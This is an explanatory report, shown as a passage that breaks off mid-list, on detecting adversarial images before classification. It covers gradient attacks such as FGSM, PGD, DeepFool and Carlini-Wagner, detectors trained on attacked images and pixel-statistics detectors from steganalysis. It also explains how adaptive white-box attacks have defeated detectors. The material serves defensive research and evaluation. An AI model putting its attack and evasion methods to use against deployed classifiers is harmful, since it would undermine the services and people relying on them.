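# Detecting adversarial images before classification: trained detectors and pixel-dependence statistics

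## Adversarial images and what a detector has to do

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

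One response is to build a classifier that resists such changes. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and screen its inputs with a detector, which gives each image a score and rejects it as adversarial when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors are trained on both adversarial images and clean ones, meaning images that no attacker has altered. Others measure how each pixel's value depends on its neighbours, an idea from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images by small pixel changes.

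### How large the change is

In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular one, which is harder to get.

Either way, the attacker works within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed. This literature mostly measures the change in one of two ways. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

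In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), adding 0.01 to every pixel gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. Changing only one pixel, from black to white, also gives an L2 distance of 1, but the L-infinity distance is now 1 as well. A budget therefore has to be stated with the distance it refers to. It also needs a pixel scale, because many authors use values from 0 to 255 instead. A budget of 8 on that scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1.

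Neither distance matches human vision very well. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, noted growing interest in alternatives and called the choice of measure an open question.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter using the simplest possible classifier, a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose the sum has 10,000 weights, each of size 0.05 and some of them negative. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one. Every change then increases the sum, which rises by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the sum by about 0.05, a hundredth as much. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them. A detector therefore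 has to find a change that is faint at every pixel and forms a pattern only across the whole image.

### The attacks

The attacks relevant here all use the gradient of the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's output is. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the loss and how quickly the loss would rise.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

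x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The attack moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε set to 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, it made one 2014 network mislabel 89.4% of the attacked images from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. People could still read digits changed this much.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. Each step moved every pixel by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, and after each step they clipped the image to keep it within the budget. With a budget of 16, their rule gave 20 steps. They called this the basic iterative method; other papers call it the iterative gradient sign method (IGSM). They used "adversarial images" for everything their methods produced, though they warned that none of the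 methods guarantees a wrong label. A detection rate over all attacked images may therefore include pictures that the classifier would have labelled correctly anyway.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it starts from a random point inside the budget. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, lets the user switch off the random start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended in many different places with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

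FGSM, IGSM and PGD all keep their changes within a limit fixed in advance. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest change that will flip the label. It treats the classifier as linear near the image, which makes the boundary between two labels a flat surface, and moves the image straight to the nearest boundary. With two pixels a and b, suppose the label depends on the sign of 3a + 4b plus a constant, and that this score is now 0.5. The shortest way to zero is to lower a by 0.06 and b by 0.08, a distance of 0.1. Real boundaries curve, so DeepFool recomputes the flat approximation and moves again until the label changes, with a final overshoot of 2% to cross the boundary. In the 2015 trials, its changes were about a fifth as large as those of FGSM, and less than a tenth as large on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The comparison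 is somewhat biased toward DeepFool because it measured changes by L2 distance, while FGSM works to an L-infinity limit.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also seeks a minimal change, but by direct optimisation. In its L2 form it searches for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(best rival score − target score, −κ)

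The scores are the network's raw outputs for each class, before it converts them to probabilities, and the "best rival" is the highest-scoring class other than the target. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target label relative to keeping the change small, and Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search. The setting κ (kappa) controls confidence. At κ = 0, the search can stop once the target's score equals its best rival's. At κ = 20, it continues until the target leads by 20, which requires a larger change and produces an example more likely to fool other networks too.

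Real image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which most earlier researchers had ignored. Carlini and Wagner rounded their adversarial images to whole numbers and repaired any that no longer fooled the classifier. In one extreme case, they changed the label that Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, gave to an image by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, so no pixel changed by more than 1 out of 255.

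### Where the detector sits

If the detector's score for an image is below the threshold, the system accepts the image and acts on the classifier's label. If the score is above the threshold, the system rejects the image or sends it to a person. Adding the detector doesn't change the classifier's weights or its accuracy on the images that get through.

The main way to make the classifier itself robust is adversarial training. In the formulation by Mądry and colleagues, an inner step finds the worst allowed change to each training image, and an outer step adjusts the network to label the changed image correctly. The training is slow and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. According to Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, the best such networks trained without extra data had by then reached about 79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a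 set of small colour images of ten kinds of object, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 (pixels from 0 to 1). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still listed adversarial training among the most promising defences, but also noted the loss of accuracy on clean images. These drawbacks help explain why researchers hoped that detection would be easier.

Tramèr also gives the strictest definition of success. A classifier with a detector succeeds on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. The share of images on which it succeeds is the robust accuracy with detection. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

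"Before classification" has to mean before anyone acts on the label, because some detectors need the classifier to run first. Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and these used quite different information. Gong and colleagues had trained a separate network on the pixels alone, so their detector could run before the classifier. Metzen and colleagues had attached theirs to the classifier's inner layers and fed it the activations, the intermediate numbers that the classifier computes on the way to a label, so it could not start until the classifier had run at least partway.

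"Decision boundary" also has two meanings. A trained detector learns a boundary between clean and adversarial inputs. The classifier has boundaries between its classes, such as "cat" and "dog", and these exist with or without a detector. The two are easy to confuse because some detectors work by probing the classifier's boundaries. One that Tramèr constructs for a proof searches every point within half the perturbation budget of an image and rejects the image if the classifier labels any of those points differently. The intuition is that an image that has only just crossed into a class, as DeepFool's do, lies close to the boundary. This kind of probing needs no adversarial training examples. Detectors based on statistics of neighbouring pixels do not use the classifier's boundaries.

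### Counting the errors

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so one pair of rates describes the detector at only one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

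Detection papers often test on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. On such a test, a detector with 95% true positives and 5% false positives is right in 95% of its alarms. Suppose the same detector screens 1,000,000 images for a service, and 100 of them are adversarial. It catches 95 of those but also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean images, which is about 50,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 527 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% with no loss of true positives.

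Nobody knows the right base rate in general, and it will differ from one service to the next. NIST relates one real case, a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed uncertain inputs to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs researchers found 100 adversarial ones, about 2%, and that was in a pile the system had already singled out as doubtful. (The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images. They had not bothered with gradients.)

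The AUC doesn't show this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no service could use in practice. Two detectors with the same AUC can have very different true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms in the example above.

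### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner's re-tests used three levels of knowledge, and most later work uses something close to them.

An attacker who is unaware of the detector may attack the classifier alone, which is called a fixed attack. A white-box attacker knows every parameter of both the classifier and the detector, and can run an adaptive attack, a single search for an image that gets the wrong label and also scores below the detector's threshold. An attacker with partial knowledge knows the detector's type and training method, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of examples made for one model to fool another. Some attackers can only submit images and see the answers. NIST reports that recent attacks of this kind on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

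NIST's definition of "white-box" includes knowledge of any defences, but a detection paper may use the term for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. This report calls that a fixed attack.

Fixed attacks are the easiest test for a detector, because they aren't designed to evade it. A detector that misses them will also miss attacks that are. Success shows that those particular attacks leave a trace the detector can pick up. Finding out whether the trace is inherent to adversarial images or specific to the way FGSM or PGD changes pixels takes experiments on what the detector responds to.

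Adaptive white-box tests, by contrast, are more conclusive when the attack succeeds. Success shows that the detector is not secure against that attacker, and such attacks have beaten detectors with near-perfect scores on fixed attacks. A failed attack could be due to a good detector or a bad attack. Carlini and Wagner found that optimising the obvious function often made a detector look far more robust than it was. Tests with partial knowledge are most useful for a detector that stops fixed attacks but not white-box ones, because they show whether keeping its parameters secret would protect it.

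Carlini and Wagner had already pointed out that a successful attack sets an upper bound on a system's robustness, and that only a proof can set a lower bound. A proof covers every change within the budget, including changes nobody has thought to try, but it holds only for the system and the distance it assumes. Tramèr's theorems instead turn a claim about detection into an equivalent claim about classification, where researchers can judge much better what is believable.

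## Trials on known attacks: detectors trained on clean and adversarial images

Four research groups published detectors in 2017 based on the same idea. A defender who knows an attack can use it to make as many adversarial images as training requires, then train a second model to tell them from clean ones. In most of the trials, the same attack produced both the training and test images, which is about the most favourable test for a detector.

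### The training recipe

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, described the recipe step by step:

1. Train the classifier on clean images as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run an attack on every training image, which doubles the size of the set.
3. Label the clean images 0 and their adversarial copies 1.
4. Train the detector to output a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the input is adversarial. The training minimises the cross-entropy, which is −log p for an adversarial image and −log(1 − p) for a clean one.

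An adversarial image that gets p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one that gets p = 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes increase it most.

A working system also needs a threshold. When a paper reports only a detector's accuracy, the detector usually picks the likelier of the two labels, which means a threshold of 0.5. A service would instead run the detector on clean images and set the threshold so that only a tolerable share of them, say 1%, exceed it. These images should be new to both the detector and the classifier, because a network may well respond differently to images it has memorised, and a threshold set on those could reject too many new ones. In a later trial, one CIFAR-10 network labelled 100% of its training images correctly but only 84% of its test images.

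Because half of the training images are adversarial, p also overstates the danger wherever attacks are rarer than that.

Researchers differ on what to do with attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. Metzen and colleagues kept them in their main trials. Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, advised using only the images that fool the classifier. The choice determines whether the detector learns to recognise failed attacks as well as successful ones.

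### What the detector reads

The simplest design is a separate network trained on raw pixels, which Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) used in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*. The classifier influences the detector only through the adversarial training images, which the attack made to fool that classifier.

Metzen and colleagues used the classifier's activations instead. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer residual network, and the detector was a small convolutional network that branched off one of its layers. Of the several branching points they tried, a middle layer worked best for FGSM and the basic iterative method. At that layer, the classifier has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps its full spatial resolution, so the detector can use the location of anomalies in the image. A different branching point worked best for DeepFool.

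Such a detector takes in about 16,000 numbers, according to the 2021 paper *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples*. The paper's own detector, DeClaW, summarizes the hidden layers in 176 statistics and passes them to a second network, which can then be much simpler.

Sperl and colleagues used only the activations of the classifier's dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. Their idea came from software testing, where "neuron coverage" measures which parts of a network a set of inputs activates. They ran clean and adversarial images through the classifier, concatenated the activations of all its dense layers, and trained an "alarm model" of six dense layers on the result. In a plot of the activations of LeNet, a small digit classifier, in reduced form, the clean and adversarial images differed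 visibly.

They recommended a separate alarm model for each attack because each attack affects the activations differently. The operator then decides whether to act on a single alarm, a majority or only a unanimous vote. Acting on any single alarm catches the most attacks but also produces the most false alarms. Five models that each flag 1% of clean images would together flag up to 5%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

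Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, deliberately threw most of the activation data away. Their detector reads a late layer of rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. In its simplest form it records only whether each unit's output exceeds a set level, so the state of the layer becomes a string of bits, c. (A finer version uses four levels.) A support vector machine, a type of classifier that compares new inputs with stored training examples c₁ to c_N, then computes

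f(c) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on whether the stored example was clean or adversarial, αᵢ is the weight of that example, and b is a constant. σ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. For bit strings, the squared distance is the number of bits that differ. With σ² = 2, a stored example that differs in 4 bits has 37% of its full influence, and one that differs in 40 bits has about 0.005%.

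The detector therefore works by matching patterns from its training data. Lu and colleagues hoped that the coarse code would drop irrelevant detail, and that an attacker would have almost no gradient to follow.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier. They first gave a theoretical argument that detection should be possible. If adversarial images followed the distribution the classifier learned from its training data, the classifier would label them correctly. It mislabels them, so the distributions must differ, and a suitable statistical test will find the difference given enough samples.

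It isn't clear from the argument how many samples are enough, and one image may be too few. Grosse and colleagues tried a test that compares two batches of images. On MNIST, it reliably detected FGSM images in batches of 50. It needed batches of 100 for images made with the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), an attack that alters one pixel at a time, choosing the one that most helps the target label. Even 500 images weren't enough to detect an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average. The test also couldn't identify which images in a batch an attacker had altered.

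To judge single images, they trained an ordinary digit classifier, attacked it, and then trained a new one with an eleventh output for "adversarial". Two-thirds of each training batch was clean and one-third adversarial. This departs from the recipe because the classifier no longer stays frozen, and its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

### Detection rates when the attack is familiar

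In these trials, the detector faced the same attacks in testing as in training. The ε values are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Detector | Images | Attack | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 99.97% | 0.04% |
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.3 (trained at 0.275); JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 99.93%; 83.76% | about 0.5% |
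| Lu and colleagues | Photographs with depth maps | Gradient attack | 81–89% | 10–17% |
| *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors* | CIFAR-10 | 11 attacks | 96% | 7% |

Gong and colleagues' result looks almost too good, and they got much the same on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. On SVHN, the classifier still labelled about 25% of the attacked images correctly, but the detector flagged essentially all of the attacked images. The detector had evidently learned to recognise what FGSM does to a picture, whether or not the picture fools the classifier.

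That may be welcome to a service that wants to know when someone is attacking it, but it is much weaker evidence that adversarial examples in general look different from clean images. Gong and colleagues reported that detection rates were always near 100% or near zero, and were near zero for changes fainter than those in training. Sperl and colleagues noted that in Carlini and Wagner's later analysis, the approach did not reach similar detection rates on datasets other than MNIST.

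The 99.93% detection rate that Grosse and colleagues report for FGSM deserves less weight for a different reason. A change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white, and MNIST digits have a plain background, so such a high rate isn't very surprising.

Grosse and colleagues ran the attacks on the new classifier, including its extra "adversarial" class. For FGSM, this is hardly a harsher test than a fixed attack, because FGSM only pushes an image away from its correct label, and the "adversarial" class is as good a destination as any wrong digit. For JSMA, they always chose a real digit as the target. The classifier detected 83.76% of these attacked images and labeled 16.22% as a wrong digit. The choice of target may explain part of the gap in detection rates between the two attacks, though JSMA also changes far fewer pixels. When the task was to spot malware in a set of Android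 apps, the extra class rarely caught the attacks.

Metzen and colleagues worked with much fainter changes. Their L-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10 ran from 1 to 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, and people could not see the difference. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for attacks that cut it below 10%. When the attacker ignored the detector, larger budgets generally fooled the classifier more often but also made the images easier to detect. DeepFool gave the attacker the best trade-off between fooling the classifier and avoiding detection, and FGSM gave the worst.

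These figures are accuracies on a test set that was half clean and half adversarial, with no separate false positive rate. Two detectors that would behave very differently in a service could therefore both score 90%. One could catch 80% of the attacks and flag no clean images, while the other could catch every attack but flag 20% of clean images.

Metzen and colleagues also tested detection on larger images, using ten random classes from ImageNet and a different classifier, VGG16. They trained the detector on 10,000 images and their adversarial copies, which had L-infinity budgets of 2 to 6 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The detector was right at least 85% of the time, except against an iterative attack with an L2 budget of 400 on the same scale, where it did no better than guessing.

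A budget of 400, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about one step out of 255. A detector trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 was still right 78% of the time at this lower budget, so the attack left a detectable trace that training at 400 had failed to pick up. Metzen and colleagues suspected that the optimiser had got stuck.

Lu and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, against FGSM, two iterative attacks and DeepFool, and published those detection rates only as curves. When training and test used the same attack, their coarse bit patterns worked about as well as the full activations that Metzen and colleagues used, which suggests that much of the useful information lies in which units are active.

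DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect, especially on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a similar class is nearly always close by, and the attack can move an image into it without producing unusual activations. When Lu and colleagues required DeepFool to move the image out of the classifier's five most likely classes, the detector did better.

Their figures in the table come from a task they devised. The classifier receives a photograph and a depth map, which records the distance to each point, and labels the pair as a real scene or a fake. One version of the detector flagged 88.6% of attacked fakes and 81.0% of attacked real scenes. It also flagged 17.1% of unattacked fakes and 11.6% of unattacked real scenes.

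Lu and colleagues added a second check, which rejects an image when the classifier has low confidence in its label. On CIFAR-10, the check rejected an image if the second most likely class had more than a quarter of the probability of the most likely one. This is suited to attacks like DeepFool, which stop as soon as the label changes and so leave the classifier's confidence low. But confidence is also low for many clean images. The check rejected 7.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and, with a looser limit of one half, 11.0% of clean ImageNet images.

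DeClaW's trial on 11 attacks is the broadest in the table, but its 7% false positive rate is far too high for most services. DeClaW could also identify the type of attack, with about 93.5% accuracy after grouping similar ones. This is impressive, but it also implies that the traces left in an image are at least partly specific to the attack that made it.

### Probing the classifier's boundary

The detectors described so far learn what attacked images, or the activations they cause, look like. Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, started instead from the conjecture that adversarial images tend to end up near sharply curved parts of the classifier's boundaries between classes, while clean images lie further away. If so, shifting the boundary slightly should change the labels of many adversarial images but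 few clean ones.

The defender can't easily move the boundary of a frozen classifier, so Tian and colleagues trained a second network, the "dual classifier", to do the same job with a somewhat different boundary. It has the same structure as the original, but with a wavelet transform layer in front. This layer splits an image into coarse content and progressively finer detail, then gives the parts different weights before they enter the network. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the two networks' outputs for the same image and rejects the image if the difference exceeds a threshold.

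Suppose the two networks' decision boundaries lie 0.2 units apart where an adversarial image crosses the original network's boundary. If the image has crossed by 0.1, it may still be on the correct side of the other network's boundary, in which case the networks disagree. A clean image 3 units from the boundaries gets the same label from both networks.

The second network should disagree about attacked images in particular, because most attacks compute their changes directly on the pixels to fool one network that reads those pixels. A network that weighs coarse and fine detail differently need not make the same mistake, although adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

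The conjecture fits DeepFool best. Carlini and Wagner's attack at a high κ pushes images well past the decision boundary, so it should leave less disagreement to detect. Tian and colleagues tested their detector on the attack it was trained on and on others, but reported only AUCs, with no false positive rates. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later targeted the detector with an adaptive attack.

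### The case for adding a detector

The most practical argument is that the classifier can stay as it is. Gong and colleagues pointed out that their detector makes no assumptions about the model it protects and works as a preprocessing step, so an owner can add it to a system already in use. Adversarial training would mean training the classifier again. (The extra class of Grosse and colleagues gives up this advantage.)

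A detector lowers a system's accuracy on clean images when it rejects some that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Metzen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. If a detector rejected 5% of clean images at random, the system would accept and correctly label only 86.7%. Tramèr's definition of success counts the full 4.6-point drop as lost accuracy. If the system's owner can send rejected images to a person, the rejections may only cause some delay and add to wages.

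The detector's rejections of unattacked images are not random. In the scene task of Lu and colleagues, the classifier alone passed 16.3% of the fakes as real when nobody was attacking. Adding the detector reduced this to 9.7%, because it also rejected many of the classifier's ordinary mistakes, but it rejected 9.4% of the real scenes too. Some false alarms are therefore useful, although they all count as errors in the false positive rate.

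Detectors also take little compute to run. The defender makes the adversarial copies and trains the detector only once. After that, a detector based on activations reuses values the classifier already computes, and the network added on top can be small. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is an exception, since it needs a second network about the same size as the classifier.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), an open software library from IBM, includes two ready-made detectors, one for pixels and another for activations. The user trains either one by calling a single function on a mix of clean and adversarial data.

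A detector alerts a system's owner to a possible attack, whereas a robust classifier only classifies the image correctly. Metzen and colleagues were thinking of semi-autonomous systems, where an alarm could switch off the automatic mode and call for a human, with a warning that someone might be manipulating the inputs. They also argued that a detector is harder to study from outside, because a system often has to show users the classifier's answer but can hide the detector's score. Hiding the score helps only if attackers can't work around its absence, and whoever sent the image can still see that it was rejected.

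### How the recipe has changed

Some researchers were already looking in 2017 for signals that didn't depend on examples of attacks. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) listed detectors that measure how uncertain a network is about its input, alongside trained binary classifiers. In feature squeezing, another early method, the defender simplifies copies of the image, for example by reducing the number of colours or smoothing them, and runs the classifier on each. If the labels differ, the system treats the image as adversarial.

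*AEGIS* (2026), which presents a detector for cameras and other vision sensors, describes a growing body of work on this second approach, which exploits the instability of adversarial images under harmless changes. Such a detector runs the classifier on several altered copies of an image and measures how much the predictions vary. High variation counts as evidence of an attack, whatever the type of attack. The reasoning resembles that behind the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, except that these detectors alter the image instead of the network.

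*AEGIS* criticises most of these detectors for relying on a few instability measures and ignoring what the picture shows. Semantic detectors instead check whether the parts of a scene make sense together, such as whether a supposed stop sign is where one would expect a sign. An attacker who can make a label stable under small changes would still have to make it fit the scene, but whether that is much harder has to be tested. Ordinary photographs also contain many odd combinations, which a semantic detector could mistake for attacks.

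Like Metzen and colleagues, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for evidence of an attack in the classifier's layers, but it does so by checking for inconsistencies between them. It aims to add as little computation as possible.

The original method, training a detector on clean and adversarial examples, is still used outside image classification. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) applied it to particle physics, where researchers train classifiers on simulated events and then use them on real ones. It trained a detector only on simulated events, clean and adversarial, and then tested it on real data that nobody had attacked. Even at thresholds above 0.8, about 80% of clean events passed as clean. But the detector flagged some of the real events as adversarial, and the paper concludes that real clean events may not all behave like simulated ones. Image services face the same problem whenever users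 send pictures unlike those the defender used to set the threshold.

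## Trials on known attacks: statistics of neighbouring pixels

Pixel-dependence detectors use the prior knowledge that a pixel in a photograph usually resembles its neighbours. An attack that raises some pixel values and lowers others weakens this resemblance, and the detector measures by how much. Most of these detectors still learn from clean and adversarial examples, but people choose the measurements in advance. A network trained on raw pixels or activations has to learn from examples what an attack does to an image.

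### Why neighbouring pixels predict one another

Most of a photograph shows surfaces whose brightness changes slowly, so adjacent pixels record nearly the same amount of light. The noise in a raw sensor reading is largely independent from one pixel to the next, but the camera then fills in missing colours from nearby pixels, reduces noise and filters the image. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) explained in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* that these steps mix neighbouring values, so even the noise in a finished photograph has a structure.

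In a set of about 10,700 grey photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, two adjacent pixels could form 65,536 different pairs of values, but in the common pairs the two values were almost equal. The differences between neighbours were distributed in nearly the same way for dark pixels as for mid-grey ones. A detector can therefore ignore the brightness and use only the difference between neighbours, which has 511 possible values. Taking differences also removes most of the picture's content, so a faint change stands out more.

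A little algebra shows which changes disturb these differences. Suppose an attack adds a change with variance s² to every pixel, unrelated to the picture. The difference between two neighbours then gains a variance of

2s²(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the changes at the two pixels. If the changes are scattered independently, ρ is 0 and the gain is 2s². If both pixels always change together, ρ is 1 and the difference gains nothing.

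If an attack changes each pixel independently by +2 or −2, on a scale of 0 to 255, the variance of the difference between neighbouring pixels rises by 8. In a patch of sky where neighbours typically differ by 1, the variance rises from 1 to 9 and the typical difference triples. In foliage where neighbours typically differ by 20, the variance barely changes, from 400 to 408. A detector of this kind should therefore do best on scattered changes in smooth areas.

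Steganalysts had for years used the dependence between neighbouring pixels to detect hidden messages. In LSB matching, a common way to hide a message, the sender raises or lowers a pixel by 1 at random wherever its lowest-order bit doesn't match the next bit of the message. The changes are invisible to people, but they are made without regard to neighbouring pixels. Adversarial attacks also make small changes to many pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues had described adversarial examples as a sort of "accidental steganography". In 2018 two groups took up the comparison and tried steganalysis on adversarial examples.

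### A linear predictor on handwritten digits

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, used one of the oldest and simplest methods. Their detector predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours:

prediction = ½ × (sum of the four side neighbours) − ¼ × (sum of the four corner neighbours)

As a 3 by 3 grid, the weights are −¼, ½, −¼ in the top and bottom rows and ½, 0, ½ in the middle row. The residual is the pixel's actual value minus the prediction. The detector then averages the residuals over all n pixels:

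p = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), with wᵢ proportional to 1/(5 + σᵢ²)

Here x̂ᵢ is the prediction for pixel i, and σᵢ² is the variance of the pixels around it, so residuals in busy areas count for less.

Suppose every pixel in a flat patch is 100, on a scale of 0 to 255, and one pixel is raised to 110. The prediction from its neighbours is still 100, so its residual is 10. The change also alters the predictions for the neighbours, giving each side neighbour a residual of −5 and each corner neighbour a residual of 2.5. The nine residuals add up to 10 − 20 + 10 = 0, so an unweighted average would not show the change. But the changed pixel's surroundings are still flat, so its weight is 1/5. The variance around each neighbour has risen to 10.9, which reduces the neighbour's weight to 1/15.9. The weighted sum is therefore 10/5 − 10/15.9, or about 1.4.

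If every pixel in the patch rises to 110, every prediction also rises to 110, because the predictor's weights add up to 1. All the residuals inside the patch are then zero, so the detector misses a uniform change, however large it is.

The sign of the change also matters. Lowering a single pixel by 10 gives −1.4, so upward and downward changes can cancel in the average. The black background pixels in MNIST images can only get lighter, which probably helps such a simple statistic work there.

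Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value of p among the 50,000 clean training images. In their tests, the detector flagged no clean images. They attacked all 10,000 test digits with PGD, using budgets from 0.01 to 0.5 (L-infinity, pixels from 0 to 1). The targets were two networks from Mądry and colleagues, one ordinary and one adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detector flagged.

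| Budget | Attacks on the ordinary network | Attacks on the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

The third column is more informative than the second. At a budget of 0.30, the detector catches every attack on the ordinary network but fewer than one in twenty on the robust one. On a first inspection, Schöttle and colleagues found that attacks on the robust network change more pixels in a homogeneous way, which keeps each pixel closer to its predicted value. This is a milder version of the uniform change in the flat patch. PGD produced these changes without using any information about the detector, simply because they fooled the robust network.

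Schöttle and colleagues argued that the two defences complement each other, because a robust classifier copes with small changes and fails on large ones, while the detector does the reverse. They put the detector in front of each classifier and counted the defence as successful on an attacked image if the detector flagged it or the classifier labelled it correctly. The success rate was at least 50% at every budget with the ordinary network and at least 96% with the adversarially trained one.

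All of these trials used fixed attacks on small, plain images. A budget of 0.10 is already about 25 steps out of 255. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) described the work as a proof of concept with a rudimentary steganalyser. Photographs are a harder test because they contain edges and textures that no simple predictor can predict accurately.

### SPAM: runs of differences

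An average of residuals also ignores the dependence between neighbouring residuals. Fridrich and Kodovský made this point about the whole family of weighted-average detectors in *Steganalysis of LSB Replacement Using Parity-Aware Features*. Features that record combinations of neighbouring residuals can use this dependence.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, took two such feature sets from steganalysis and applied them to adversarial photographs. (They presented the work at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019.) The smaller set is SPAM, the subtractive pixel adjacency matrix of Pevný and colleagues. Its computation has four steps:

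1. Choose a direction, say left to right, and subtract each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it: Aⱼ = Xⱼ − Xⱼ₊₁.
2. Take the differences three at a time. For each combination of values, estimate the probability that the third difference is x when the first was z and the second was y. This is a second-order Markov chain, a model in which each value depends on the two before it.
3. Keep only differences from −3 to 3. Each of the three differences then has 7 possible values, which gives 7³ = 343 probabilities.
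4. Repeat this in all eight directions. Average the four horizontal and vertical tables into one, and the four diagonal tables into another. The total is 2 × 343 = 686 features.

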